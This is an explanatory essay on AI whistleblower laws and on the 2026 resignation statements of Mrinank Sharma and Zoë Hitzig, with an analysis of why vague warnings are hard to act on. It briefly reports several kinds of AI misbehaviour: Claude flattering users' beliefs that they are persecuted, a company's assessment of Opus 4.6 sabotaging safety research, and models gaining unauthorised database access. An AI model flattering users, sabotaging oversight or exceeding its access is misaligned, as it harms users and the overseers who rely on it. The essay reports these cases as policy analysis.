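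Early drafts of SB 53 also covered contractors, board members and corporate officers. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed them and limited the new protection to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents. Wiener later told the Public Press that he couldn't remember the details, and his staff didn't answer questions about who had asked for the changes. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators had narrowed other parts of the bill "to address opposition concerns", for example by dropping independent audits and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

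Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the limits. Gandhi told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies feared employees would reveal proprietary information or misuse the protections, and that this risk would grow as more people were covered. The sponsors wanted to protect the public while taking the companies' concerns about trade secrets seriously.

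This is a better argument for limiting who can receive a report than for limiting who can make one. A confidential report to the Attorney General doesn't give a company's secrets to its competitors. SB 53 also requires officials to strongly consider trade secrets and security before they pass a report to another part of government. However, protecting more people could lead to more mistaken reports, which companies and officials would have to spend time on.

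Restricting the law to covered employees has one advantage, according to the Institute for Law & AI, because people whose job is to assess risks are likely to make better-informed reports. The drawback is that the first person to notice a dangerous flaw may be someone else, such as an engineer who sees odd behaviour during training.

The omission of contractors is more serious, because AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers to make sure that their contractors' practices also comply with the law, because California defines "employee" broadly and can treat two companies as joint employers of the same person. A contractor who works full-time for one AI company might therefore qualify for protection, but couldn't be sure before making a report.

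Outside testing organisations have even less protection. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, point out that legislators removed them from the bill at a late stage. If a company ignores an outside evaluator's warning, a confidentiality agreement can stop the evaluator from taking the warning to a regulator.

### Is the threshold too high?

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes many serious dangers. A foreseeable accident that would kill 40 people doesn't qualify unless it would also seriously injure enough others or cause enough damage. Hundreds of deaths that a model would contribute to one at a time don't qualify either, because they wouldn't arise from a single incident. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out falls outside the category for autonomous attacks, however large it is. According to the Institute for Law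 & AI, New York's general whistleblower law, by comparison, can protect a report of significant harm to a single person.

The institute fears that employees will stay silent because they can't calculate whether a new kind of risk meets the threshold. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, told the Public Press that an employee would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much damage a hazard would cause.

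The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. For example, an evaluator with test results showing that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon doesn't have to predict the exact number of victims. The standard is harder to meet for disputed risks such as loss of control.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, and any employee who reports a violation that has caused no harm, such as a misleading statement. The San Francisco Public Press also reported that the law mostly protects employees only after harm has occurred, but this confuses two parts of the law. Most critical safety incidents do involve actual harm, but the list of incidents determines which employees are covered and what companies must report. It doesn't limit what employees can report.

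New York had protected reports of dangers that break no law since 2022, and California's own health care law covers unsafe conditions that may not break any law. Wiener told the newspaper that SB 53 was the first of its kind that he knew of, and he was also wrong if he meant that it was the first to protect such reports. SB 53 did extend this protection to some AI employees in California, where many of the leading companies are based.

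Luskin, a critic of the law, praises its secure internal channel and its requirement to tell employees about their rights. Luskin also notes that California courts already allow employees to sue for wrongful discharge if their dismissal violates public policy, and argues that this gives AI employees significant rights without SB 53's high thresholds. It isn't clear how such claims would work alongside the new law.

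Ganz and Koch argue that the state could make up for many of the law's weaknesses by interpreting it generously. The law gives some support for this, since it requires judges to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. Judges could count security engineers as covered employees, for example. They would find it much harder to lower the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, because the number is explicit.

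### The first year

An employee who makes a protected report also needs the person who receives it to understand it. Ganz and Koch describe a survey by Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, in which every respondent from a leading AI company had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch don't give the number of respondents, and people who answer such a survey may be unusually worried. But California did have very little AI expertise when it passed SB 53, and Ganz and Koch report that the Attorney General's office announced it was hiring an AI expert.

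Officials' powers are also limited. The Attorney General can sue a company that violates the transparency rules. SB 53 can also protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law, but the Institute for Law & AI finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene in such cases, and no federal authority with established jurisdiction over such risks. Officials can pass the report to the governor, the legislature, federal agencies or other state agencies.

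The law requires the companies to let employees report anonymously through internal channels, but it doesn't require the Attorney General to accept anonymous reports. Covered employees' reports to the state are still exempt from public records requests, and the Attorney General can't publish information that would compromise an employee's confidentiality.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice. The study explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices but gives officials ways to check the companies' claims. It treats several basic choices as still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident information. It also notes that some risks that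 were hypothetical when the law passed have since become real, as AI models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

In an undated note for companies' lawyers, Gray and Noveroske wrote that the Office of Emergency Services hadn't yet released its official system for reporting incidents and was offering contact details in the meantime.

There are no official figures yet on how many employees have used the law. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymised information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. This should show whether employees are using the state channel. There is no publicly known court ruling on who counts as a covered employee.

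Federal policy could also weaken the law. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the US attorney general to challenge state AI regulations in court. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amended act resembles California's law in most respects, but Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, found that it doesn't address whistleblowers. Employees in New York will have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers more kinds of worker and smaller dangers than SB 53 does. Once the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, they will also be able to report violations of it under section 740.

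Illinois followed California more closely. Its SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, protects covered employees who report to the state's Attorney General or emergency management agency, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can act on the problem. It also changes the state's general whistleblower law to forbid retaliation against people who disclose a violation of SB 315 in good faith. METR notes that this provision doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so it might protect an employee who goes to a newspaper or posts the information online. Even on that reading, the employee would have to disclose a violation, not just express general alarm.

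## The resignation letters of February 2026

AI researchers Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig resigned from Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively, on 9 February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect. Both explained their decisions publicly, Sharma in a farewell letter on X and Hitzig in a *New York Times* essay two days later. Neither accused their employer of breaking the law. Hitzig objected to a particular business decision, while Sharma wrote about values and a world in crisis, and readers disagreed about whether he was accusing Anthropic of anything.

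### Mrinank Sharma's farewell

Sharma joined Anthropic in August 2023 after finishing his doctorate, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*. He led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team from its start in early 2025. The team studied how to stop people from misusing Claude, the company's AI model, for example by making its safeguards harder to get around.

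Sharma wrote the letter to his colleagues and then shared it on X on his last day. Later that week he copied it, with its four footnotes, into a blog post, *Why I Left Anthropic*. He begins the letter by thanking his colleagues for their kindness, brilliance and willingness to make difficult decisions, and writes that he has achieved what he wanted to at the company.

He then says that he studied the causes of sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its users), developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and put them into use, and wrote one of the first AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough). He was especially proud of his recent efforts to help Anthropic live up to its values through "internal transparency mechanisms", and of a final project on how AI assistants could "make us less human".

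The week before he left, Sharma published a study he had co-written on a similar subject. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reports that the study analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found Claude validating some users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. Claude also wrote complete personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. Sharma therefore gave the public detailed evidence of a problem with Anthropic's product while he still worked there, but he doesn't present this problem as his reason for leaving.

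In the second half of the letter, he writes that "the world is in peril" and that people's wisdom must grow as fast as their power to affect it. He doesn't know what he will do next, but he hopes to write, perhaps study for a poetry degree, and do more coaching and community work. He ends with William Stafford's poem "The Way It Is", about someone who holds on to a thread that other people struggle to see. On X, he added that he was moving back to the UK and would become "invisible for a period of time".

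### Claims about Anthropic and claims about the world

In the most alarming sentence of the letter, Sharma warns of peril from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises". He doesn't blame Anthropic or any other company for this peril. In the first footnote, he mentions the term "poly-crisis" and recommends a philosophy book.

He criticises Anthropic in only one passage, where he writes that he repeatedly saw "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" during his time there. He says he saw this in himself, in society as a whole, and in the organisation, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He doesn't explain which values he means or where the pressures came from, and he cites no example of Anthropic giving in to them. The passage could describe a company that sacrificed safety for revenue or one whose staff were tempted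 to do so and usually resisted.

Sharma doesn't allege that Anthropic broke a law, its published safety policy or any other rule. In a footnote to the same passage, he writes that he had discussed the subject in more detail in two internal papers. One is called *Planning for Ambiguous and High-Risk Worlds*, and the title of the other is *Strengthening our safety mission via internal transparency and accountability*. He says he would like to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevent him.

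This footnote is the most useful part of the letter for an investigator because it gives the titles of two documents that a regulator or legislator could ask to see. It also shows that Sharma had put his thoughts in writing inside the company. The documents may not describe any wrongdoing, since their titles would suit proposals for improvement just as well as complaints.

The other two footnotes are about a Mary Oliver poem that Sharma read to colleagues on a retreat, and a Buddhist teacher whose phrase "ways of knowing" he borrowed.

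### How readers filled the gaps

Sharma's post drew more than 7 million views, according to The Deep Dive. Some journalists made his criticism sound sharper than it was. PJ Media (2026) cut the words "within myself" and "throughout broader society" from its quotation, so the pressures seemed to exist only at Anthropic. LBC, a British radio broadcaster, reported that he was leaving because of these pressures. Sharma said he was leaving to explore the questions that mattered most to him and to contribute in a way that felt true to his integrity.

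Some news coverage raised controversies that Sharma's letter hadn't described. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* discussed the letter alongside Anthropic's fundraising and its work with the US Department of Defense and the data company Palantir, none of which Sharma mentioned. Business Today (2026) noted that Anthropic had launched a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, only days earlier. It cited unnamed "industry observers" who suggested that the rush to release products might have compromised the safety protocols that Sharma's team maintained. It gave no evidence for this beyond the timing.

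The day after Sharma resigned, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, for instance by tampering with the company's systems or its safety research. Anthropic had promised such reports when it launched its previous model, Opus 4.5, so it would have had to publish this one even if Sharma had stayed. It judged the risk "very low but not negligible", but admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its capability thresholds. South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) describes how people read Sharma's letter and the report as one story, in which a safety leader quits and the company hurries to defend itself.

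It is harder to dismiss a connection between Sharma's letter and the new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic released on 24 February. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the original policy, the company had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic dials back AI safety commitments* (Ramkumar and Wells, 2026) reported that Anthropic was softening the policy to stay competitive with other AI companies. To some readers, this looked like the pressure Sharma had described. The blogger Savine wrote in *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects* that Sharma had named that pressure two weeks earlier.

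*The Anthropic-Pentagon Standoff* (2026), an anonymous chronicle, claims that people familiar with the matter linked Sharma's departure at least partly to the policy change. This evidence is weak because the chronicle is fiercely partisan and, although it lists several news organisations as sources, doesn't attribute this claim to any of them. Sharma didn't mention the policy in his letter or in the note he published with it that week. If the claim is true, he knew about a specific decision that mattered to the public and gave readers no way to identify it, but if it is false, people just connected his letter to the next piece of bad news about Anthropic.

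Other readers made fun of the letter. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* and PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* both applied the word "vaguepost" to Sharma. To vaguepost is to hint at trouble online without explaining it. Gizmodo asked whether he would now act as a whistleblower, and answered that he planned to study poetry. PC Gamer quoted a joke that the AI safety resignation letter had become "a distinct literary genre", with Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ilya Sutskever among its earlier authors.

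Both articles mocked the book in the first footnote, which promotes a philosophy called "CosmoErotic Humanism", but neither mentioned the confidential documents in the second. Hawley's copy of the letter and the one the writer Iain McGilchrist posted on his blog left out all four footnotes, so many people who thought they had read the whole letter would not have known the documents existed.

McGilchrist had a much higher opinion of Sharma. In *AI and me and a hero called Mrinank*, he praised both Sharma and Hitzig for their "courageous stand" and hoped many other AI workers would follow them. Sharma had written to him days earlier about his own research on how AI assistants affect people, so McGilchrist knew more about the background than most readers.

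News organisations also presented the resignations as part of a wave. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) grouped Sharma with people who were quitting in protest or going public with serious concerns. CNN (2026) reported that two xAI co-founders had left within 24 hours of each other that week. Their reasons were unclear, and Elon Musk attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation.

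People leave AI companies for many reasons, even when they are worried about AI. Dylan Scandinaro, another safety researcher who left Anthropic that month, gave a warning as grave as Sharma's when he announced his departure, writing of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm", but he was leaving to become head of preparedness at OpenAI.

### Anthropic's response and Sharma's silence

Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for Sharma's work on AI safety research, but that he was not the head of safety and had not been in charge of the company's broader safeguards. The NDTV headline *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* makes the common mistake of calling him the head of safety. The distinction matters because the leader of one research team may know much less about a company's release decisions than its head of safety does.

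The statement, as CNN reported it, didn't address Sharma's remark about pressures. He hadn't described an incident, so Anthropic had little to rebut. The company could have published or summarised the two documents, but employees might write less candidly if they expected it to release their internal papers whenever an author resigned.

In the note he published with the letter, Sharma wrote that he hadn't expected so much interest and had only wanted to say goodbye "honestly, lovingly". News programmes and podcasts had invited him to appear. He wrote that he had a lot he wanted to share but would first enter a period of silence, as he had always intended, and he promised that readers would hear from him soon. He didn't confirm or deny any of the theories about why he had left.

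### Zoë Hitzig's objection to advertising

Hitzig is an economist and a published poet. According to *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* (Edwards, 2026), she resigned on the day OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She had worked there for two years, helping to shape how the company built and priced its models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) gives the title of her essay as "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit".

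The Indian newspaper DT Next republished the essay in full. Hitzig doesn't think advertising is wrong in itself, because AI is expensive to run and somebody has to pay for it. Her argument has four steps:

1. People have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, their relationships and their religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda.
2. Advertising based on those conversations could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent.
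3. OpenAI has promised to label advertisements clearly, place them below ChatGPT's answers and stop them from influencing what it tells users. The first advertisements will probably follow these rules.
4. Advertising revenue will give the company strong incentives to override its rules later.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which Hitzig supports by comparing OpenAI with Facebook. Facebook once promised that its users would control their data and vote on changes to its policies. It later abolished the votes, and the US Federal Trade Commission found that some changes Facebook had marketed as improving privacy had made private information public. Hitzig also cites reports that OpenAI already tries to increase its number of daily users, probably by making ChatGPT more flattering.

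One company's history can't prove what another will do, and Hitzig offers no inside evidence that OpenAI plans to weaken its rules. She relies on published reports even for the push for more daily users, not on anything she saw at work. But her forecast is testable, because readers can check whether OpenAI runs advertisements and what it has promised about them, then watch whether it keeps those promises.

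She also takes the case for advertising seriously. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and the top subscriptions to the leading chatbots cost $200 to $250 a month, so advertising could keep powerful AI from becoming a luxury. Anthropic had promised never to run ads in Claude, but Hitzig points out that Claude had far fewer users and a completely different revenue strategy.

She suggests three ways to keep AI widely available without leaving a company free to exploit its users' data:

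- **A surcharge on business customers.** Companies that use AI for valuable work once done by employees would subsidise free or cheap access for everyone else. American telecoms companies already pay into a fund that keeps phone and broadband service affordable in rural areas and for poorer households.
- **Binding oversight of advertising.** A board of independent experts and users' representatives would decide which conversations OpenAI could use to target advertisements. Hitzig cites German companies that must give workers seats on their supervisory boards.
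- **Independent control of data.** A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users would hold their data. Members of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, decide case by case whether to share their health records with researchers.

Hitzig admits that none of these would be easy. A surcharge, for instance, might drive business customers to a competitor without one. But OpenAI, its users or a legislator could consider each proposal and explain what was wrong with it.

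### Whistleblowing, protest and saying goodbye

Of the four kinds of speech set out at the start, both statements are mainly public statements of opinion. Sharma revealed the titles of two internal documents but not what was in them. Hitzig supported her opinion with facts, but they were already public. De George's conditions for going public give a more detailed comparison:

| De George's condition | Sharma | Hitzig |
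|---|---|---|
| The product will do serious harm | Describes a global peril but doesn't blame it on an Anthropic product | Predicts that advertising could manipulate ChatGPT's users |
| The employee has told superiors | Wrote two internal documents, but doesn't say who read them | Doesn't say |
| The employee has tried every internal channel, including the board | Doesn't say | Doesn't say |
| Documented evidence would convince an impartial observer | Refers to documents that he can't share | Cites OpenAI's promises, Facebook's record and press reports |
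| Publicity will in fact prevent the harm | Doesn't ask anyone to do anything | Proposes three alternatives, with no evidence that OpenAI would adopt them |

Neither of them shows that they met the first three conditions, which De George thought an employee must meet before going public. This criticism is less serious than it sounds, because the conditions are meant to justify a breach of loyalty, and Hitzig was debating a decision that OpenAI had announced itself. An economist who had never worked there could have made the same argument. Her job gave her credibility and an audience, but she didn't expose anything secret.

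For the same reason, her essay doesn't fit Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing well. She didn't reveal a hidden practice, and she wrote that advertising was neither immoral nor unethical. The essay is closer to what De Maria calls protest. SB 53 wouldn't have protected it, because she addressed it to the public. Manipulating consumers isn't one of the catastrophic risks the law covers, so a private report to California's Attorney General probably wouldn't have qualified either, unless she had reason to think that OpenAI was violating SB 53.

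Sharma's letter may have been a farewell rather than a protest. He thanked his colleagues, described his work and told them what he hoped to do next, which included studying poetry, as people often do when they leave a job. South First concludes that the letter "does not accuse. It laments." On this reading, critics who complain about the lack of evidence are judging a goodbye as if it were a formal complaint. Sharma may have had no misconduct to report, and he didn't owe the public an accusation before he left.

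But Sharma also published the letter. His colleagues knew him and could ask what he meant by "pressures", while strangers on X knew mainly that he had led a safety team at a company whose models might be dangerous. South First argues that people will inevitably treat such a person's public departure as a signal. When someone in that position writes that the world is in peril and that confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing more, readers can reasonably suspect that he knows of a danger at the company. Geoffrey Hinton had avoided this ambiguity by saying that he had no complaint about Google. Sharma could have said whether his own fears concerned a particular decision at Anthropic without disclosing what was in the documents.

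## Why vague warnings are hard to act on

Mrinank Sharma wrote his farewell letter for colleagues and never presented it as a complaint, but comparing it with a regulator's complaint form shows what an outsider would need to know before following it up. Journalists, legislators and ordinary readers have fewer powers than a regulator, so they depend even more on the details a writer gives them.

### Sharma's letter on a regulator's form

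A tip to the SEC only has to include the name of at least one subject, which can be just a website or a social media account, and a description of the alleged wrongdoing. Sharma's letter meets the first requirement because it concerns Anthropic, but it arguably fails the second. The letter describes pressure to set aside what matters, which isn't wrongdoing unless somebody gives in to it.

The SEC form has many more questions. The answers below come from Hawley's reproduction of the letter and from the footnote about confidential papers in Sharma's own copy.

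| What the SEC asks | What Sharma's letter provides |
|---|---|
| Who is the complaint about? | Anthropic, then a privately held company; no individual |
| When did the conduct begin? | No date; he refers to his whole time there, about two and a half years |
| What kind of complaint is it? | Only "other" fits; the main categories include offering fraud, insider trading and false financial statements |
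| Is the complainant an insider? | Yes, an employee until 9 February 2026 |
| Has the complainant reported the violation internally? | Unclear; he wrote two internal papers, but doesn't say whether they reported a violation |
| What are the facts, in detail? | People at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" |
| Why do the facts break securities law? | No answer |
| What supporting materials exist, and where? | The titles of the two papers; Anthropic presumably has copies |
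| How did the complainant get the information? | He saw it himself |

An SEC official who received this form could ask Anthropic for the two papers but couldn't explain what violation they might prove, because the answer about the facts doesn't describe any events.

Most AI hazards are outside the SEC's powers, so Sharma shouldn't be expected to have explained a breach of securities law. But the letter also lacks much of the information that other agencies would need. The CFTC, which regulates US derivatives markets, also asks for all the facts in detail and an explanation of why they break the law it enforces. California's Attorney General can act on violations of SB 53, but would need to know which rule a company broke and what it did.

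Here is an invented tip: "On 3 March the company told investors that it had finished the biosecurity tests on its new model. The test log shows that two of the five tests never ran. The head of evaluations approved the release by email that morning." This tip answers most of the SEC's questions, and an investigator could start by asking for the log and the email.

The SEC has brought cases over similar false claims. In fiscal year 2025, it charged the founder of Nate, an AI company, with raising more than $42 million by allegedly misleading investors about the company's use of AI, according to the agency's annual results, reprinted by CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026).

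### How many tips the SEC receives

The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, nearly 19% more than the year before and about 147 a day. In the same period, it filed 456 enforcement actions, fewer than one for every 100 tips, and closed another 1,095 matters it had investigated. These figures don't show what share of tips succeed, because several tips can concern the same case, some cases begin without a tip, and a fraud case can take two years or more to prepare.

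The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports about 27,000 whistleblower tips, up from about 24,980 the year before, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen. Two people sent roughly 12,000 of the 2025 tips and more than 14,000 of the previous year's. Tips from everyone else therefore rose by more than a third, from about 11,000 to about 15,000.

A tip to the SEC is more useful if it names the person responsible, because two-thirds of the agency's standalone enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 charged at least one individual (SEC, 2026). The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions that year and gave whistleblower awards to 65 people, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). It gave awards to 48 people in fiscal 2025.

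Staff in the SEC's Office of Market Intelligence examine each tip and pick out the ones that justify more work. According to the SEC, they then assign those tips to a regional office, a specialist unit or an enforcement group at headquarters. A vague tip is at a disadvantage because staff would have to work out what it was about before deciding whether it was true. WilmerHale expects the SEC's new AI office to speed up document review. Software may also help staff sort tips and documents faster, but it can't supply details the writer left out, such as dates.

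Detailed knowledge remains useful after an investigation begins. The SEC describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions between many entities, identified key witnesses and documents, and helped staff prepare subpoenas (legal demands for evidence). This saved the staff significant time.

US federal courts also require detail in fraud claims. Under Rule 9(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the person suing must state the circumstances "with particularity". Judges usually require them to say who made the false statement, what it was, when and where it was made, and why it was misleading. They can describe the other side's knowledge and intentions in general terms, because outsiders can rarely prove these at the start.

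A judge can dismiss a lawsuit that lacks these particulars, often before the plaintiff has seen any internal documents. The rule protects people's reputations from unsupported accusations of fraud and discourages plaintiffs from suing in the hope of finding fraud later. It also makes insiders more important, because an outsider may strongly suspect fraud but be unable to say when it happened or who was responsible.

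### What readers need from a warning

Fortune (2026) reported that Sharma's letter received roughly 1 million views in 48 hours, well below the 7 million that The Deep Dive reported. Even the lower figure is a large audience, but the letter doesn't ask its readers to do anything.

Disaster researchers have found that the public needs much the same information as a regulator. In *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (1990), Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen reviewed decades of research on floods, hurricanes, industrial accidents and other emergencies. They found that people rarely act as soon as they hear a warning. People first have to understand it, believe it and decide that it applies to them, and they usually check it with others.

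People are more likely to act on a warning if it is specific about the hazard, the place and the time, and tells them what to do. Sharma's letter warns of AI, bioweapons and other crises happening now across the whole world. It doesn't tell readers what to do about them, so even those who believed all of it would have to work that out themselves.

Mileti and Sorensen also emphasise that a warning should be consistent, both within itself and across the sources people hear it from. A vague message makes conflicting versions more likely because journalists have to interpret it. Business Today took Sharma to mean that humanity's technical abilities were outstripping its moral foresight, while NDTV reported that he had resigned over conflicts with the organisation's values. Depending on which article they read, people might worry about civilisation or about Anthropic.

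People can respond to a flood warning by leaving town, but hardly anyone can do anything directly about an AI company's unreleased model. A warning about AI therefore has to suggest a different kind of action, such as asking a legislator to obtain a particular document.

Mileti and Sorensen argued that, contrary to popular belief, a false alarm doesn't make people ignore the next warning as long as somebody explains why the expected danger didn't arrive. If a researcher warns that a particular model will help amateurs make a pathogen and it doesn't, the researcher or the company can explain the mistake. Nobody can show that a general warning was mistaken, so readers may tire of such warnings without learning anything.

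Even words that seem to describe the size of a risk can mislead. In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, while a State Department official had understood the odds to be much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance.

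Wintle, Fraser and colleagues studied this problem in *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), an online experiment with 924 participants. They used seven expressions, such as "very unlikely", that US intelligence agencies define as ranges of probability. Some participants saw only the words. Others saw the official range in brackets after the words, or could display it by clicking a link or hovering over the text.

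Participants who saw only the words interpreted them in line with the official definitions 32% of the time on average, compared with 66% for those who saw the numbers in brackets. The other two formats made no substantial difference. A number therefore makes a warning much clearer, though many people still misread it. The word "peril" has no official definition, and Sharma didn't attach a number to it.

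### How much a warning should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives. It compares how often the evidence would appear if the belief were true with how often it would appear if the belief were false. In this case:

Chance of a hazard after a warning = (chance of the warning if there is a hazard × chance of a hazard beforehand) ÷ overall chance of the warning

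The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 2,000 safety researchers resign from AI companies, and 200 of them (10%) have left a company that is hiding a serious hazard. Some of the 2,000 publish a vague letter about danger, and some make an allegation that outsiders can check.

| | Vague letter | Checkable allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a researcher publishes it if there is a hidden hazard | 30% | 10% |
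| Chance that a researcher publishes it if there isn't | 20% | 0.5% |
| Number published by the 200 who left a company with a hazard | 60 | 20 |
| Number published by the other 1,800 | 360 | 9 |
| Chance that there is a hazard, given the warning | 60 out of 420, or 14% | 20 out of 29, or 69% |

The vague letter raises the chance of a hidden hazard only from 10% to about 14%, because many people write gloomy letters for other reasons, such as being worried about the whole industry, unhappy at work or ready for a change. The checkable allegation raises it to about 69%, because people seldom invent an accusation that others can quickly disprove and that could get them sued.

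An investigator can also test the checkable allegation. If the test log exists and two tests are missing, the probability rises close to 100%. If the log shows that all five tests ran, the probability falls sharply. With the vague letter, it stays at 14% until somebody finds out more.

The answer depends on the invented numbers, especially the 20%. Someone who thinks researchers hardly ever write alarming farewell letters without a hidden reason might lower that figure to 5%, and the letter would then raise the chance of a hazard to 40%. People who disagreed about Sharma's letter may have agreed on what it said but differed on how often someone would write such a letter about a company with nothing to hide.

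When a researcher leaves without making a checkable allegation, readers learn very little about whether the company has a hidden hazard. In this example, 90% of the researchers who leave a company with a hidden hazard make no such allegation, so the absence of one lowers the chance of a hazard only from 10% to about 9%.

### Why people write vaguely anyway

Confidentiality agreements are the most obvious reason warnings are vague, since the main US whistleblower laws don't protect someone who posts an employer's secrets online. Employees leave out details to be cautious, sometimes on a lawyer's advice.

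Defamation law, which lets people and companies sue over false statements that damage their reputation, also protects opinions more than factual claims. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court refused to exempt every statement labeled as opinion, but it confirmed that a statement on a matter of public concern must be provable as false for anyone to be liable for it. A former employee who writes "I have lost faith in the leadership" is therefore much safer than one who writes "the leadership faked the test results". The second statement isn't defamatory if it is true, but defending it in court could be expensive.

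Hinting at misconduct can still expose a writer to a defamation claim. The US Supreme Court gave the example of someone who says that, in their opinion, Jones is a liar. This implies that the speaker knows facts that prove it, so Jones might still be able to sue. A writer who sets out accurate facts and then draws a harsh conclusion from them is usually in a stronger position. In England and Wales, the defence of honest opinion requires the writer to have indicated, at least in general terms, what the opinion was based on.

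Some details are dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards. Even a vaguer description could help people with bad intentions work out which model to try and what kind of question to ask. A researcher who knows such details has a good reason to tell the public less than they tell a regulator or the company's security staff.

People also feel loyal to their colleagues, as Sharma clearly did. In a small team, describing a bad decision can identify the person who made it, even if the writer doesn't name them. That person may be a friend, have argued against the decision in private, or be someone the writer hopes to work with again.

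Finally, some writers are vague because they aren't sure. In at least 90% of the well-known cases that Beri and Baker studied, the whistleblower knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and in 80% the wrongdoing was ongoing. An AI researcher may have noticed a worrying trend in several experiments, or may doubt that a company will behave responsibly when its models become more capable. The researcher can't honestly turn this into an allegation about a particular event, but can be precise about the uncertainty, for example by estimating a 10% chance of a serious accident within two years and explaining why.

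### When precise messages aren't believable

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel identified a different obstacle in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a speaker has information that a listener must act on. The speaker can say anything without direct penalty, and the listener can't check it. They proved that if the two want different things, the speaker can't credibly send a fully precise message, and that the most informative messages possible become less precise as their interests diverge.

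Suppose an AI model's danger is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The public wants precautions that match the danger, so a danger of 40 calls for precautions of 40. A researcher knows the true figure but always wants 10 points more precaution than the public does.

1. If the public believed exact figures, the researcher would report a danger of 40 as 50 in order to get more precaution.
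2. The public would expect this and subtract 10. The researcher would then have a reason to add 20, and so on, so exact figures would stop meaning anything.
3. A cruder system can work, in which the researcher calls any danger below 30 "low" and any danger above 30 "high". The public responds with the middle of the range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high".
4. The researcher now has no reason to lie. If the danger is 20, the researcher wants precautions of 30, and 15 is closer to that than 65 is. If the danger is exactly 30, the researcher wants 40, which is equally far from both, so the line between the two messages holds.

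The researcher could use three different messages if they wanted only 5 points more precaution than the public did. If the gap were 25 points or more, nothing the researcher said would be informative.

This helps explain why a safety researcher's precise estimate of danger may persuade few people. Readers who think safety researchers always want more caution will discount the estimate and conclude only that the researcher is worried. But the result doesn't excuse every vague letter, because both sides in the model know exactly what "high" means, whereas readers of Sharma's letter couldn't agree on what the letter meant.

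Another assumption of the model is that the listener can't check anything. A researcher who points to a test log doesn't need to be trusted, because an investigator can read the log. Giving up something valuable, such as unvested shares, can also make a warning more believable, but listeners still don't learn from it what the danger is.

### What vague warnings can still do

A vague warning can lead other people to ask precise questions or share what they know. A journalist might ask the company whether it has changed its safety policy, a legislator might request the documents mentioned in a footnote, and a colleague who knows more might come forward. A lawyer's noisy withdrawal works this way too, though its recipients already know roughly what it means.

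Vague warnings may also come earlier than specific ones. A researcher who waits for proof that a model is dangerous may get it only after an accident. Hazards that nobody has defined yet are hard to describe precisely, and a rule that people should speak only when they can give specifics would silence some who had noticed a real problem.

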